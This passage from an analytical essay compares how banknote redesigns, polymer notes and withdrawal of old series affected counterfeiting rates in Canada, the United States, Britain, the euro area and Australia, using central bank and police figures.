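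Most of the increase came from the $20 note, where passed fakes rose from 2,911 to 12,909, and the $100, where they rose from 8,495 to 18,887. Passed fakes of no other current note rose by more than 2 per cent. This suggests that a few productive operations caused the increase, rather than a general loss of protection. Offset presses produced 65 of the roughly 20,400 passed and seized fakes in the RCMP's figures for 2015, and about 111,000 of 185,000 in 2025. Seized notes dominate those totals, so a few large police seizures could explain much of the change. Still, the shift to presses reverses the trend of the 1990s, when home equipment displaced them. One possible reason is that polymer stops amateurs with inkjet printers more reliably than it stops professionals.

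The two redesigns also differed in how much money they could save. The Bank of Canada spent about $29.2 million between 1997 and 2006 to develop and issue the Journey notes. By 2009, annual losses from passed counterfeits were $9.5 million lower than in 2004. If the notes caused even half of that drop, the savings would cover the $29.2 million in about six years, ignoring the extra cost of printing the notes.

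Cutting counterfeit losses from their 2010 level could not have paid for the switch to polymer. Passed fakes cost Canadians only $2.6 million that year, while the Bank spent close to $20 million developing the Frontiers notes, and banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines. The case for polymer therefore depends on preventing another outbreak like Windsor, and on durability. A polymer note costs 23 cents and a paper one 10 cents, but the polymer note lasts at least 3.5 times as long, which makes it cheaper per year of use.

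### How digital printing changed American counterfeiting

American police once caught most fake money before anyone could spend it. From 1970 to 1985 about 90 per cent of the counterfeit currency in the Secret Service's records was seized money, as Quercioli and Smith found, and only about 10 per cent had passed. Between 2000 and 2007 about 80 per cent had passed. They attribute the reversal mainly to digital printing, which spread among forgers with remarkable speed:

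| Year | Digital share of passed $20 fakes | Digital share of passed $100 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| 1996 | 29.5% | 15.4% |
| 1997 | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| 1998 | 88.2% | 53.1% |
| 2004 | 98.5% | 55.2% |

These shares exclude a class of counterfeits from Colombia. Counterfeiters using older printing methods had to print a large batch and store it, which gave police something to find. Someone with a scanner and an inkjet printer can make a few notes at a time and spend them the same day, so police have much less to seize. The $100 did not follow the same trend as the $20, probably because people check it more carefully.

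The public's exposure to fakes rose over the same decades. Counterfeits passed to the public increased by 75 per cent relative to all dollars in circulation between 1970 and 2007, and by about a third after 1990. The increase was probably larger for people in the United States, because the circulation figure includes dollars held abroad, and the foreign share was growing. Yet forgers' known output, passed and seized together, shrank relative to circulation. If passed notes went from 10 to 80 per cent of that output while their own rate rose by 75 per cent, the total fell by 78 per cent.

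New security features introduced during this period did not reverse the trend. Notes of the 1990 series, first issued in 1991, had a security thread and tiny printing, according to Judson and Porter's *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide*. The 1996 series, whose $100 note came out in the middle of the digital boom, added a larger portrait, a paper watermark and ink that changes colour with the viewing angle. The passed rate might have risen further without these changes, but nobody can observe how often forgers with modern printers would have succeeded with the old design.

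### Two American measures that disagree

In 1996 the Federal Reserve's sorting machines found 56.7 suspected fakes for every million $100 notes processed. By 2023 they found 7.6, a fall of 87 per cent, according to Judson, who used the Federal Reserve's records. Most of the fall came between 1996 and 2004, when the rate dropped by 63 per cent while the new $100 was replacing the old one. The Federal Reserve had replaced about a third of the outstanding stock within the first year. The next $100 came out in 2013 (Richards, *Big Changes Are Coming to U.S. Cash*), and the decline after it was slower, from 12.3 per million in 2012 to 11.4 in 2016 and 7.6 in 2023.

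By contrast, the Secret Service's figures for counterfeit money passed inside the United States rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $43.4 million in 2004, $80.6 million in 2012 and $102.0 million in 2023. A reader could conclude from the Federal Reserve's rate alone that the new notes had almost eliminated counterfeiting, or from the passed value alone that they had failed.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the passed value becomes a rate too. American currency in circulation grew from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023. Judson assumes for simplicity that half of it is in the United States. The rate is then:

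passed value per million dollars = passed value in the year ÷ (total circulation in millions of dollars ÷ 2)

For 2023 this is $102.0 million ÷ 1,150,000, or about $89. For 2000 it is $147, using half the circulation of 2001, the nearest available figure. For 2005, when Americans lost $56.2 million and total circulation was $759 billion, it is $148. On this measure, counterfeiting hardly changed between 2000 and 2005, then fell by about 40 per cent by 2023.

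That estimate depends on the share of dollars held abroad, which nobody knows exactly. Earlier work by Judson and Porter put it between a half and two thirds. If it rose from a half in 2005 to two thirds in 2023, the later rate becomes $133 and the fall shrinks to 10 per cent. Judson thinks the foreign share rose only moderately, in which case the true fall is somewhere between 10 per cent and the original estimate. The calculation also counts cash saved at home as if people were spending it. Demand for cash surged during the pandemic, and notes held as savings lower the measured rate without reducing the risk to shops.

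The larger difference between the two measures is the stage at which fakes are detected. A counterfeit reaches the Federal Reserve only if shops, customers and a commercial bank have all missed it. Judson and Porter, using data from the early 2000s, reported that people and banks found five or six fake $100 notes for each one that the Federal Reserve found. Judson's ratio for recent years, which covers all denominations, is about 30 to 1. If the two ratios are comparable, the Federal Reserve's share of detected fakes fell from roughly one in six or seven to about one in 31. That much of a shift to earlier detection could explain the entire fall in the Federal Reserve's $100 counterfeit rate since 2004, even if forgers were still passing as many fakes relative to the notes in use.

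New features may have caused that earlier detection, but better machines in commercial banks would have the same effect on the figures. The Federal Reserve's rate also covers notes that return from abroad, so it partly reflects counterfeiting in other countries. The passed value per million dollars is the better of the two measures for losses in American shops.

The same caution applies to Judson's comparison of the official estimates for 2005 and 2023, which fell from about one fake in 10,000 notes to one in 80,000. Judson explains that part of the improvement comes from better evidence about how briefly fakes survive. If a counterfeit lasted one month on average in both years, passed value would imply one fake dollar for every 81,000 in domestic circulation in 2005 and one for every 135,000 in 2023, the same 40 per cent fall as before. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore a correction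 to the older estimate.

Fake $100 notes account for most of what Americans lose to counterfeiting, and made up $76 million of the $102 million in counterfeits passed in 2023. Fake $20 notes made up another $14 million. Nearly 90 per cent of the fakes of the $20 and smaller notes made little or no attempt to imitate the security features, so the forgers were relying on people not to check and had not defeated the redesign. High-quality fakes of these denominations were worth less than $2 million.

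### The redesigns side by side

| Redesign | Measure | Before or at issue | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, colour notes, 1970–76 | Passed rate of each denomination | Peak year | 93–99% lower |
| Canada, Journey notes with stripe, 2004–06 | Passed fakes per million notes | About 470 (2004) | 326 (2005), 221 (2006), 45 (2009) |
| Canada, polymer notes, from 2011 | Passed fakes per million notes | 35 (2010) | About 35 (2014), 9 (2016), 15 (2019), 7 (2021), 9 (2024), about 17 (2025) |
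| United States, $100 of 1996 | Suspected $100 fakes per million processed | 56.7 (1996) | 41.3 (2000), 21.1 (2004) |
| United States, $20 of 2003 and $10 of 2006 | Passed dollars per million in domestic circulation, all denominations | About 147 (2000) | About 148 (2005), about 89 (2023) |
| United States, $100 of 2013 | Suspected $100 fakes per million processed | 12.3 (2012) | 11.4 (2016), 8.4 (2020), 7.6 (2023) |

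The American figures cannot be used to judge whether Canada had more counterfeiting, because the measures differ. Quercioli and Smith give rates that are more comparable to Canada's. Between 1990 and 2007, Americans passed an average of 72 fake $20 notes a year for every million $20 notes in circulation, and 81 fake $100 notes for every million $100 notes. Even if those rates are doubled to allow for dollars held abroad, they are only about a third of Canada's rate in 2004. Canada therefore had more to gain from a redesign, which may be one reason its counterfeiting rate fell so much more steeply.

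Canada's record also gives some idea of how long protection lasts. Serious counterfeiting of the striped $100 began about four years after the stripe appeared, and polymer fakes multiplied between five and eight years after the first polymer notes. Counterfeiting did not return to its previous peak in either case. The colour notes of the 1970s seem to have resisted counterfeiting for longer, but cheap colour copiers had not yet been invented when they were issued.

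Both countries are now preparing another redesign. The Bank of Canada (2026) unveiled a vertical $20 on 3 September 2026 and plans to issue it in early 2027, with a new $5 soon afterwards. It has also begun work on security features for the $50 and $100, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The $20 and $100 are the two notes whose counterfeits surged in 2025, but the Bank was already developing the new $20 in 2024.

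In the United States, Judson expected a new design to begin circulating in 2026. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the dollar, reported in March that its next $10 was on schedule for production that year, but this does not mean the note will be issued by then. More than 10 million machines around the world handle dollars, and according to the Bureau's *currency redesign* page, manufacturers receive samples before a new note is issued so that they can adapt the machines. Quercioli and Smith wrote in 2015 that counterfeiting forces an American redesign every seven to ten years, but the $20 has kept its 2003 design for 23 years.

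## Replacing old notes in Britain and the euro area

Forgers can keep copying an old series for as long as shops accept it, as they did with Canada's paper notes, and they already own the equipment. But this gets riskier as the genuine old notes disappear. Suppose a million genuine old notes and 100 fakes are in use. Once the central bank has replaced 90 per cent of the genuine notes, the same 100 fakes circulate among only 100,000 genuine ones, and an old note is ten times as likely to be fake. At 99 per cent, it is about a hundred times as likely. The forger's risk therefore depends heavily on saturation, the share of a denomination's circulating notes that belong to the new series. When saturation is high, a cashier has good reason to inspect or refuse every old note.

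A central bank can wait for old notes to leave circulation, as the European Central Bank (ECB) has done so far, or it can set a date after which shops don't have to accept them, as the Bank of England does.

### A model of the 1996 $100 note

When the United States issued its redesigned $100 note in 1996, it promised to keep honouring the old one and set no deadline for exchanging it. Green and Weber (1996), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, examined whether such a policy could reduce counterfeiting in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*

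In the model, traders meet at random, sell goods for money and later spend the money on goods they want. Everyone recognises a new note, but a seller can't tell a genuine old note from a fake. Traders occasionally meet an official, who exchanges genuine old notes for new ones and confiscates fakes. A trader who loses a fake can make another at a cost of c. Forging continues as long as holding a fake is worth more than c.

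The model has three possible outcomes. In the first, forging never stops. Officials eventually replace all the genuine old notes, so sellers know that any old note they see is fake, and they accept it anyway. They do so only if a known fake is worth more to them than their unsold goods, which requires:

k × u × (ρ + k) > c × S × (ρ + k + n)

Here k measures how many traders hold goods, n measures how many hold new notes, u is the benefit of a purchase, ρ is the interest rate and S is the share of officials in the population. When genuine money is scarce (a low n), a seller may prefer to accept a fake today rather than wait a long time for a customer with a real note. Plentiful new money, frequent confiscation and a high cost of forging all make the inequality more likely to fail. If it fails, forging must eventually end, because sellers will come to refuse old notes and forgers won't pay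 to make notes they can't spend.

The second outcome is immediate. Everyone refuses old notes because they expect everyone else to, and forging stops at once.

In the third, forging stops even though people still accept old notes, because a fake is no longer worth the cost of replacing it. This can take a long time. In a simulation of 600 periods, forgers replaced every confiscated fake until period 426 and then stopped forging. The number of fakes did not fall until then, and Green and Weber warned against calling the American policy a failure too soon.

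The third outcome is the least convincing. Fakes lose value in the simulation partly because a trader who has one confiscated and does not replace it can never trade again, which leaves everyone with fewer customers. A real economy would hardly slow down because its fakes had disappeared. It is more believable that enough confiscation would end forging even without a new note, and that the new note reduces the amount needed.

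An official withdrawal date would deliberately produce something like the second outcome, since it gives every shop a reason to expect others to refuse the old notes. The United States had reason to avoid this because foreigners held much of its currency. Old $100 notes made up more than a quarter of the value of all the money in Russia, and Green and Weber thought that removing them abruptly would shrink Russia's money supply even more severely than America's shrank at the start of the Great Depression.

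Their model leaves out forgers who learn to copy the new note. So it can explain why fakes of an old series might die out, but it can't predict whether total counterfeiting stays low afterwards.

### Britain's paper and polymer notes

The Bank of England replaced its paper notes one denomination at a time and withdrew each within three years. People can exchange withdrawn notes at the Bank indefinitely, so the notes keep their value. A freedom of information disclosure by the Bank of England (2026) gives the dates it issued the polymer notes and how many paper notes have come back since.

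| Denomination | Polymer note issued | Last day of paper note as legal tender | Paper notes not returned by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 13 September 2016 | 5 May 2017 | 31% |
| £10 | 14 September 2017 | 1 March 2018 | 7% |
| £20 | 20 February 2020 | 30 September 2022 | 8% |
| £50 | 23 June 2021 | 30 September 2022 | 12% |

A total of 356 million paper notes had still not been returned by March 2026. Withdrawal works more by making old notes hard to spend than by removing them all.

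Forgers at first rarely copied the polymer notes. *Reports of counterfeit banknotes plummet after shift to new fivers and tenners* (Mason, 2019) gives figures that the consumer website MoneySavingExpert obtained from the Bank. By the end of April 2019, the Bank knew of 46 fakes of the polymer £5 and 63 of the polymer £10. People had reported 11,039 fakes of the paper £10 in its last six months. That is about 1,800 a month for the paper £10, compared with about three a month, or roughly 0.04 ppm a year, for the polymer £10.

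This comparison makes polymer look somewhat more effective than it was, because counterfeiting of the £10 had been falling for years. The Bank of England counted 249,000 fake £10 notes in 2013 and 23,000 in 2016, a fall of 91 per cent before the polymer version existed.

The national total of counterfeits did not fall when the polymer £5 and £10 arrived, because most forgers were copying the £20. The table gives counterfeits in thousands. The totals include the few fake £5 notes, and the rates are based on the notes in circulation each February.

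| Year | £10 | £20 | £50 | All notes | ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 303 | 27 | 355 | 104 |
| 2017 | 43 | 403 | 33 | 480 | 131 |
| 2018 | 8 | 434 | 38 | 481 | 133 |
| 2019 | 3 | 405 | 46 | 455 | 120 |
| 2020 | 8 | 159 | 23 | 190 | 48 |
| 2021 | 8 | 90 | 34 | 134 | 30 |
| 2022 | 6 | 198 | 21 | 226 | 49 |
| 2023 | 4 | 115 | 6 | 126 | 27 |
| 2024 | 5 | 87 | 6 | 99 | 22 |
| 2025 | 15 | 178 | 5 | 200 | 42 |

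In 2019 the £20 and £50, the two notes still printed on paper, accounted for 99 per cent of British counterfeits. Some forgers may have switched to them from the £10, but not enough to explain the rise in fake £20 notes. The number of these fakes rose by 229,000 between 2015 and 2017, and the polymer £10 came out only in September 2017.

According to Reid, one gang counterfeited the paper £20 on commercial offset presses and imitated its holographic stripe and security thread with hot foil stamping. A court jailed the gang's members for conspiring to supply more than £12 million in fakes, of which £1.8 million entered circulation. The investigation was the main reason bulk seizures reached 536,000 notes in 2019.

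If the £1.8 million was all in £20 notes, the gang put 90,000 of them into circulation. The number of fake £20 notes fell by 246,000 in 2020, so even if the gang had spent all of its notes in 2019, losing its output would explain at most a little over a third of the drop.

### Did withdrawal matter?

Most of the fall in counterfeits happened while the paper £20 and £50 were still legal tender. Counterfeits dropped by 71 per cent between 2019 and 2021, and the Bank didn't withdraw the two notes until September 2022. The polymer £20 may have helped before then by quickly replacing most of the paper £20s. The Bank issued 1.53 billion new £20 notes in the year to February 2021, when 2.24 billion were in circulation, so about two thirds were probably polymer after one year. But the pandemic cut cash payments in the same months, and the two effects can't be separated using the annual totals.

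Fakes of the £20 more than doubled in 2022, the paper note's last year as legal tender. Fakes of the £10 had also risen, from 23,000 to 43,000, in the year its polymer version came out and the end of the paper note approached. Forgers may have hurried to spend their stock before the deadline, or people turning in old notes may have brought banks fakes that would otherwise have been found later or never. The reopening of shops after the pandemic probably also contributed to the 2022 rise.

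The number of fakes fell again after the deadline. Fake £50 notes fell from 21,000 in 2022 to 6,000 in 2023, and fake £20 notes fell from 198,000 in 2022 to 115,000 in 2023 and 87,000 in 2024. The 2024 total of 99,000 was the lowest in more than 30 years, according to Bira (2026), a British association of independent retailers. We would expect this fall if withdrawing old notes reduces counterfeiting, but measuring from 2022, an unusually high year, exaggerates it. The 2024 total was only 26 per cent lower than in 2021, before the surge.

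### Forgers turn to polymer

Counterfeits doubled to 200,000 in 2025. Fake £20 notes accounted for 91,000 of the 101,000 increase and fake £10 notes for 10,000, while the number of fake £50 notes fell slightly.

The Bank does not say how many of these fakes imitate polymer notes, but most almost certainly do. A forger would struggle to spend a fake paper £20 three years after shops stopped having to accept it. Also, few of the 2025 fakes can be old ones that people have only just handed in. Reid put the number of paper notes still out in July 2024 at 395 million, so about 39 million came back over the next 20 months. Even at the 2019 counterfeiting rate for £20 notes, about 200 ppm, fewer than 8,000 of those would have been fake.

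The £10 is the clearest case because its paper version stopped being legal tender in 2018. Counterfeits of the polymer £10 have risen from about 40 a year to about 15,000, or 12 per million notes.

It is less clear how good these copies are. *Fair or fake?*, a notice from the Birmingham business group Colmore Business District, relayed a warning from the Bank about a very small number of £10 and £20 fakes printed on plastic. The paper £20 and £50 were still the main targets at that time, so forgers had started working with plastic before the paper notes were gone. Other forgers still use paper. *Know your Scottish Polymer £20 notes*, by the National Crime Agency's Harris (2024), advised shops to check that a note is plastic and "not just a paper copy", which suggests that cashiers don't always notice.

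Harris was writing about notes from Scottish banks, which the Bank of England does not include in its count. Polymer had greatly reduced counterfeiting of these too, but English shops were accepting a growing number of fake £20 notes from Clydesdale Bank. Most lacked the colour-changing ink of the real note. A few were more deceptive and imitated the holographic foil, but their images did not move. Forgers may have chosen Scottish notes because cashiers in England seldom see them. If so, a note can be the easiest target because the people who receive it don't know what it should look like, even if it isn't the oldest.

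Counterfeits of the polymer £20 surged five years after the note was issued, and counterfeits of the polymer £10 surged after eight, which matches the delay in Canada. Polymer still offers some protection, since the 2025 rate for the £20 was 65 ppm, about a third of its 2019 level. The Bank of England (2026) is already preparing its next series.

### The euro's slower replacement

Euro notes entered circulation in 2002. The second series, named Europa after the mythological figure in its security features, came out in stages. Coin World's *Counterfeiting of euro bank notes falling as new series circulates* (2019) lists the €5 in 2013, the €10 in 2014, the €20 in 2015, the €50 in 2017, and the €100 and €200 in May 2019. The first series remains legal tender, and national central banks withdraw its notes as they receive them.

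Euro counterfeiting peaked at 64 ppm in 2009, according to Mitchell's *Low Levels of Euro Counterfeiting for 2022*. The ECB published later counts in press releases, including *Euro banknote counterfeiting at historically low level in 2021* (2022) and *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2023* (2024). The Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025) gives the next year's count. Rates marked "about" are estimates based on the number of notes in circulation.

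| Year | Counterfeits | ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 670,000 | about 45 |
| 2017 | 694,000 | about 33 |
| 2018 | 563,000 | about 26 |
| 2020 | 460,000 | 17 |
| 2021 | 347,000 | 12 |
| 2022 | 376,000 | 13 |
| 2023 | 467,000 | 16 |
| 2024 | 554,000 | 18 |
| 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |

Over a third of the fall from 64 to 12 ppm came before the Europa series could have had much effect. Few forgers copied the €5, which was the first note in the series. According to an ECB statement in Finextra's *Eurosystem revamps EUR10 note to tackle counterfeiters*, counterfeits rose by 11.4 per cent in the second half of 2013, just after the new €5 appeared, and more than three quarters of them were €20 and €50 notes. Forgers could keep copying those two denominations for years.

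The timing of the next fall better matches the introduction of the new series. Counterfeits dropped by 19 per cent in 2018, the first full year in which both the €20 and the €50 had Europa versions. In the Bundesbank's *Significantly fewer counterfeit banknotes in Germany*, a board member credited the Europa series for a 20 per cent fall in Germany, to about 58,000 fakes. There were far fewer fake €20 notes and 12 per cent fewer fake €50 notes. The first series was still valid, so a new note can apparently reduce counterfeiting even if the old one is not formally withdrawn.

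In Germany that gain did not last. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* reports almost 68,000 fakes in 2025, more than in 2018. Many had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitated no security features. Forgers had mostly made €10 and €20 notes this way, but in 2025 they increasingly made €50 notes too. Across the euro area, the ECB's percentages imply that fake €50 notes doubled from about 117,000 in 2021 to 236,000 in 2025, while fakes of all other denominations combined became rarer. The situation in Germany improved slightly in the first half of 2026, with about 30,000 fakes, although the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* records a 61 per cent rise in fake €100 notes.

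Withdrawing the first series of euro notes would do little to stop prop money made for films, because someone who accepts a note marked "Prop copy" has not checked the security features of either series. Withdrawal would do most to hinder forgers who try to make good imitations, because they could no longer copy the easier design.

### Comparing the two currencies

Between 2019 and 2021, counterfeits fell by 71 per cent in Britain and 38 per cent in the euro area, but withdrawal can't explain the difference because the old notes were still valid in both places. The years after Britain's last withdrawal deadline are a better test. From 2022 to 2024, British counterfeits fell by 56 per cent, while euro counterfeits rose by 47 per cent as spending recovered from the pandemic. In 2025, however, British counterfeits doubled and euro counterfeits fell by a fifth. From 2022 to 2025, the British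 rate went from 49 to 42 ppm and the euro rate from 13 to 14, which is little evidence that withdrawal reduced counterfeiting.

The two currencies also differed in ways unrelated to deadlines. Britain changed from paper to plastic, while the Europa notes are still paper. Britain's counterfeiting rate in 2018 was about five times the euro's, so it had much more room to fall. A few forgers can also shift either currency's figures. According to Reid, Italian police believed that a man they arrested in Naples in 2024 had made 27 per cent of the fake euros found in 2023. That would be about 126,000 notes, more than the drop in euro counterfeits in 2025.

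Comparing the £10 and £20 within Britain avoids some of these problems, because both notes circulated in the same shops under the same police. From 2017 to 2019, as the Bank replaced and withdrew the paper £10, fakes of the £10 fell by 93 per cent, while fakes of the £20, still on paper, stayed above 400,000 a year. But the Bank issued the new £10 and withdrew the old one within six months, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two changes. Measuring what withdrawal adds would require the two central banks to publish their counts by series, as the Bank of Canada did for 2016 to 2020.

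## How forgers caught up with Australia's polymer notes

Australia finished replacing its paper notes with polymer in 1996, fifteen years before Canada began and twenty before Britain. Its counterfeiting figures therefore cover one polymer series from its first years until forgers could copy it, and continue through the introduction of a second series.

Forgery had prompted the change to plastic. In December 1966, high-quality fakes of Australia's new paper notes began to circulate, even though the design was considered state of the art. The Reserve Bank of Australia asked government scientists for notes that would be much harder to copy, and they proposed plastic. A commemorative polymer note came out in 1988, and a full series followed between 1992 and 1996. By then counterfeiting was rising again, and the Reserve Bank puts the national rate for 1996 at 16 ppm.

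The counterfeiting rate fell after the switch to polymer. It was between 5 and 10 ppm in the early 2000s, with a low of 5 ppm in 2004, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the NGB Upgrade Program* (2021). It then rose slowly, climbed more steeply from about 2010 and peaked at 27 ppm in 2015. It has since returned to roughly its 2004 level. In the table, the rates for the two highest denominations come from the Bank's *Detected Australian Counterfeits by Denomination*. The figures marked "about" are its counts divided by an estimate of the notes in circulation.

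| Year to December | All notes (ppm) | $50 (ppm) | $100 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 16 | – | – |
| 2004 | 5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 2013 | about 17 | 29.4 | 16.0 |
| 2015 | 27 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| 2018 | 15 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| 2020 | 10 | 9.3 | 28.3 |
| 2021 | 9 | 9.5 | 21.6 |
| 2024 | about 5 | 3.9 | 11.4 |

The early figures are less precise than the later ones, because until 2009 many fakes went straight to the police and the Reserve Bank never saw them. That year it opened a laboratory that examines every fake, which could make counterfeiting appear to rise. The effect was probably small, since the rate for the $50 rose only from 12.1 ppm in 2008 to 14.5 in 2009. The newest figures tend to be too low, because fakes can take months to reach the laboratory. For example, the Reserve Bank first reported 25 ppm for 2015 and later raised the figure to 27.

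Much of the rise came in spikes that a few criminal groups caused in 2001–02, 2010 and 2014–15, and the rate fell after police shut them down. In the first quarter of 2015, 14,471 fake $50 notes were detected, 45 per cent of that year's total for the denomination. Such peaks depend on which forgers are active, so the quieter periods between them are a better guide to how secure the notes remained. The rate for the $50 fell to 7.5 ppm after the first spike but only to 15.5 ppm after the second. Forgers were passing more fakes even though they had fewer opportunities. Cash fell from 62 per cent of consumer payments in 2010, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Counterfeiting* (2011), to 37 per cent in 2016.

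### What became cheaper for forgers

In the 1990s, printing fakes on plastic took traditional methods and a great deal of labour. Polymer fakes appeared as early as 1997, but not in noticeable numbers until 2010, by which time computers, imaging software and colour printing had become cheap and widespread. According to the Reserve Bank's 2021 review, forgers could now get printers that made good copies in large quantities, at moderate cost and with moderate skill. As in Quercioli and Smith's model, falling costs like these can undo the benefit of a redesign even if nobody finds a flaw in it.

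The share of fakes printed on polymer rose from just over 20 per cent to around 60 per cent in the decade to 2021. At first the polymer fakes tended to be of high quality, and from 2015 to 2018 more than 35 per cent of all fakes were that good. Police then closed several of the most skilled operations, and by 2021 the share of high-quality fakes was the lowest in a decade. But the polymer share stayed high, because even careless forgers could by then print on a material that had once stopped almost everyone. The spread of polymer to poor fakes is clearer evidence that the notes' security had weakened with age than the national counterfeiting rate, which a few arrests can change.

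Some of the other features stayed hard to copy for longer. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Counterfeit Story* reports that the fakes from one large operation imitated every visible feature. But in 2019 the Reserve Bank still described successful copies of the tiny text, the see-through register or the raised print as rare. A cashier who examined any of these closely could have caught most fakes, so the forgers were relying on cashiers to give the notes only a quick glance.

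The Reserve Bank had anticipated the danger. In May 2006 police in Colombia seized partly printed Australian $100 notes on plastic film, and in 2007 the Reserve Bank began work on a second polymer series. It issued the first of the new notes nine years later, a year after counterfeiting peaked.

### A second series, and a fall that had already begun

The Reserve Bank issued the new series, called Next Generation Banknotes, one denomination at a time. The $5 came out in September 2016, the $10 in 2017, the $50 in October 2018, the $20 in 2019 and the $100 in October 2020. Old notes remain valid, and the new series has replaced them slowly. By June 2025 it made up around 70 per cent of the $5 and $10 notes in circulation, just over half of the $20 and $50 notes, and 20 per cent of the $100 notes, according to the Reserve Bank's annual report for 2024/25. People keep many of the larger notes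 as savings, so these wear out slowly and seldom return to a bank.

By June 2022 the Reserve Bank knew of only about 50 fakes of the new series, all low quality. The national counterfeiting rate had fallen by two thirds since 2015, but these figures alone don't show that the new notes caused the fall.

But counterfeiting of the $50 fell hardly any faster after the redesign than before it. The rate dropped from 60.6 ppm in the year to June 2015 to 25.5 ppm in the year to September 2018, just before the new version came out, a fall of about 23 per cent a year. Over the next six and a half years it fell to 4.1 ppm, or about 25 per cent a year. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the earlier fall, and the decline might have stalled without the new note. In its 2021 review, the Reserve Bank acknowledged that the new series was not the primary reason for the national decline and gave more credit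 to police operations.

### The Reserve Bank's regression

In 2022, two members of the Reserve Bank's staff, Leigh Mann and Siddarth Roche, tried to isolate the effect of the new notes. They used monthly counterfeit counts for each denomination from 2016 onwards, and the Reserve Bank published their equation:

counterfeits = δ × saturation + β × cash lodgements + denomination effect + year effect + error

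Each observation covers one denomination in one month. Saturation is in per cent. Cash lodgements are the value of that denomination deposited at cash depots, in billions of dollars, and serve as a measure of how much of it people are spending. The denomination effect controls for forgers always copying some notes more than others, and the year effect controls for anything that changes counterfeiting of every note by the same amount in a given year. The coefficient δ measures how the number of fakes of a note changes as its new version spreads, holding lodgements and both effects constant.

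Mann and Roche estimated the equation twice, first with one saturation effect for all notes and then with an additional effect for the $50 and $100. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | One effect for all notes | Additional effect for $50 and $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, per percentage point | −1.96 (1.12) | −0.11 (1.19) |
| Additional effect for $50 and $100 | – | −6.87 (1.85) |
| Cash lodgements, per $1 billion | 146 (15.54) | 101 (19.25) |
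| Observations | 198 | 198 |

In the second version, a rise of ten percentage points in saturation reduces the monthly fakes of a $50 or $100 note by 10 × (0.11 + 6.87), or about 70. Mann and Roche describe this as around 5 per cent of monthly detections, but that is a share of the fakes of all denominations combined. In 2021, 70 a month was about 9 per cent of the $50 fakes and about 9 per cent of the $100 fakes. For lower denominations, the estimated reduction is about one fake a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

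The result for smaller notes is less informative than it looks. The only "lower denomination" in the regression may be the $20, since the 198 observations would fit three denominations over 66 months and the article's other analysis of saturation covers only the $20, $50 and $100. An average of about 43 fake $20 notes turned up each month from 2016 to mid-2021, so a reduction of 70 was impossible. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ten more points of saturation runs from 24 fewer fakes a month to 22 more, so the new $20 could have halved counterfeiting of that note without the regression detecting it.

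The result for the larger notes depends mainly on the $50. The new $100 came out only in October 2020 and made up 10 per cent of $100 notes by 2022, so its saturation had changed little. Mann and Roche were largely comparing the $50 before and after its redesign with notes that had changed less. They could do this because the new notes were issued in different years, but counterfeiting of the $50 was already falling. Their equation has no separate trend for each denomination, so the estimated effect of the new $50 could include a fall that would have happened anyway.

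Police action could bias the regression in the same way. The year effect removes only changes that affect every denomination equally, so it would not remove the effect of a raid on a workshop that prints fake $50 notes. The Reserve Bank thought police work was the most likely reason for the fall in fake $50 notes, while a few producers, including one suspected specialist, kept up the supply of fake $100 notes. In the regression, a fall caused by police raids would look much like one caused by the new $50. If some forgers switched from the $50 to the $100, the estimate would also exaggerate the overall benefit, because the regression would count their move as a success for the new $50 even if they passed as many fakes as before.

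The standard errors may also be too small. One operation can supply fakes for many months, so 198 observations from a few denominations contain less information than 198 independent ones. Mann and Roche tested their separate estimate of the effect of lockdowns with several alternative equations, but report no such tests for saturation. They also did the work in the Reserve Bank's Note Issue Department, which had an interest in showing that the programme had succeeded, although it had played down the new series a year earlier. An outside replication would be useful.

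Even if the estimate is right, it explains less than a third of the decline in fakes. Fake $50 notes fell from about 1,530 a month in the year to September 2018 to 320 in the year to March 2025. Raising saturation from zero to 50 per cent would account for 350 of the 1,210 fewer fakes a month, or 29 per cent. Fake $100 notes fell from about 950 a month in the year to September 2020 to 460 in the year to March 2025. With saturation at 20 per cent, the new note would account for 140 of the 490 fewer fakes a month, also 29 per cent. Both shares are more likely to be too high than too low because of unmeasured police action and switching between denominations.

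The estimate also can't hold at every level of saturation, because it implies that replacing the remaining old $50 notes would remove about another 350 fakes a month, more than now turn up. A model of percentage changes would be more realistic and give a fairer test of the $20 note.

### Are forgers copying the second series?

Forgers are copying the new series, but in small numbers. The Reserve Bank's annual report for 2024/25 records 854 fakes of the new series since 2016, up from about 50 three years earlier. Only 118 of the 7,870 fakes found that year imitated the new series, including 82 fake $50 notes and 32 fake $100 notes. The Reserve Bank reports 0.2 fakes per million notes for the new series and 11 per million for the old one, and judges the fakes of the new series to be of lower quality on average.

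The $50 provides the fairest comparison, since old and new versions exist in nearly equal numbers. Fakes of the old $50 outnumbered fakes of the new one by 3,256 to 82, or about 40 to 1. The true difference may be larger, because old notes are more likely to be held as savings, leaving fewer in circulation for fakes to blend in with.

This doesn't prove that the new notes are hard to copy, because forgers can still use the old design. In Canada, polymer fakes multiplied only as paper notes disappeared. Australia's old notes may take a long time to disappear. The new design's share of $50 notes rose by only about 3 percentage points in 2024/25, and at that pace it would take another ten years to reach 80 per cent.

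Counterfeiting of the old $50 has also become much rarer, although its design has not changed and forging equipment has not become more expensive. The 2024/25 count implies a rate of about 7 ppm, or perhaps 10 once late reports arrive, down from about 60 at the 2015 peak. An ageing note can therefore have a low counterfeiting rate if other conditions are favourable. Police work and falling cash use are the most likely reasons for the fall, and greater suspicion of old notes may have helped.

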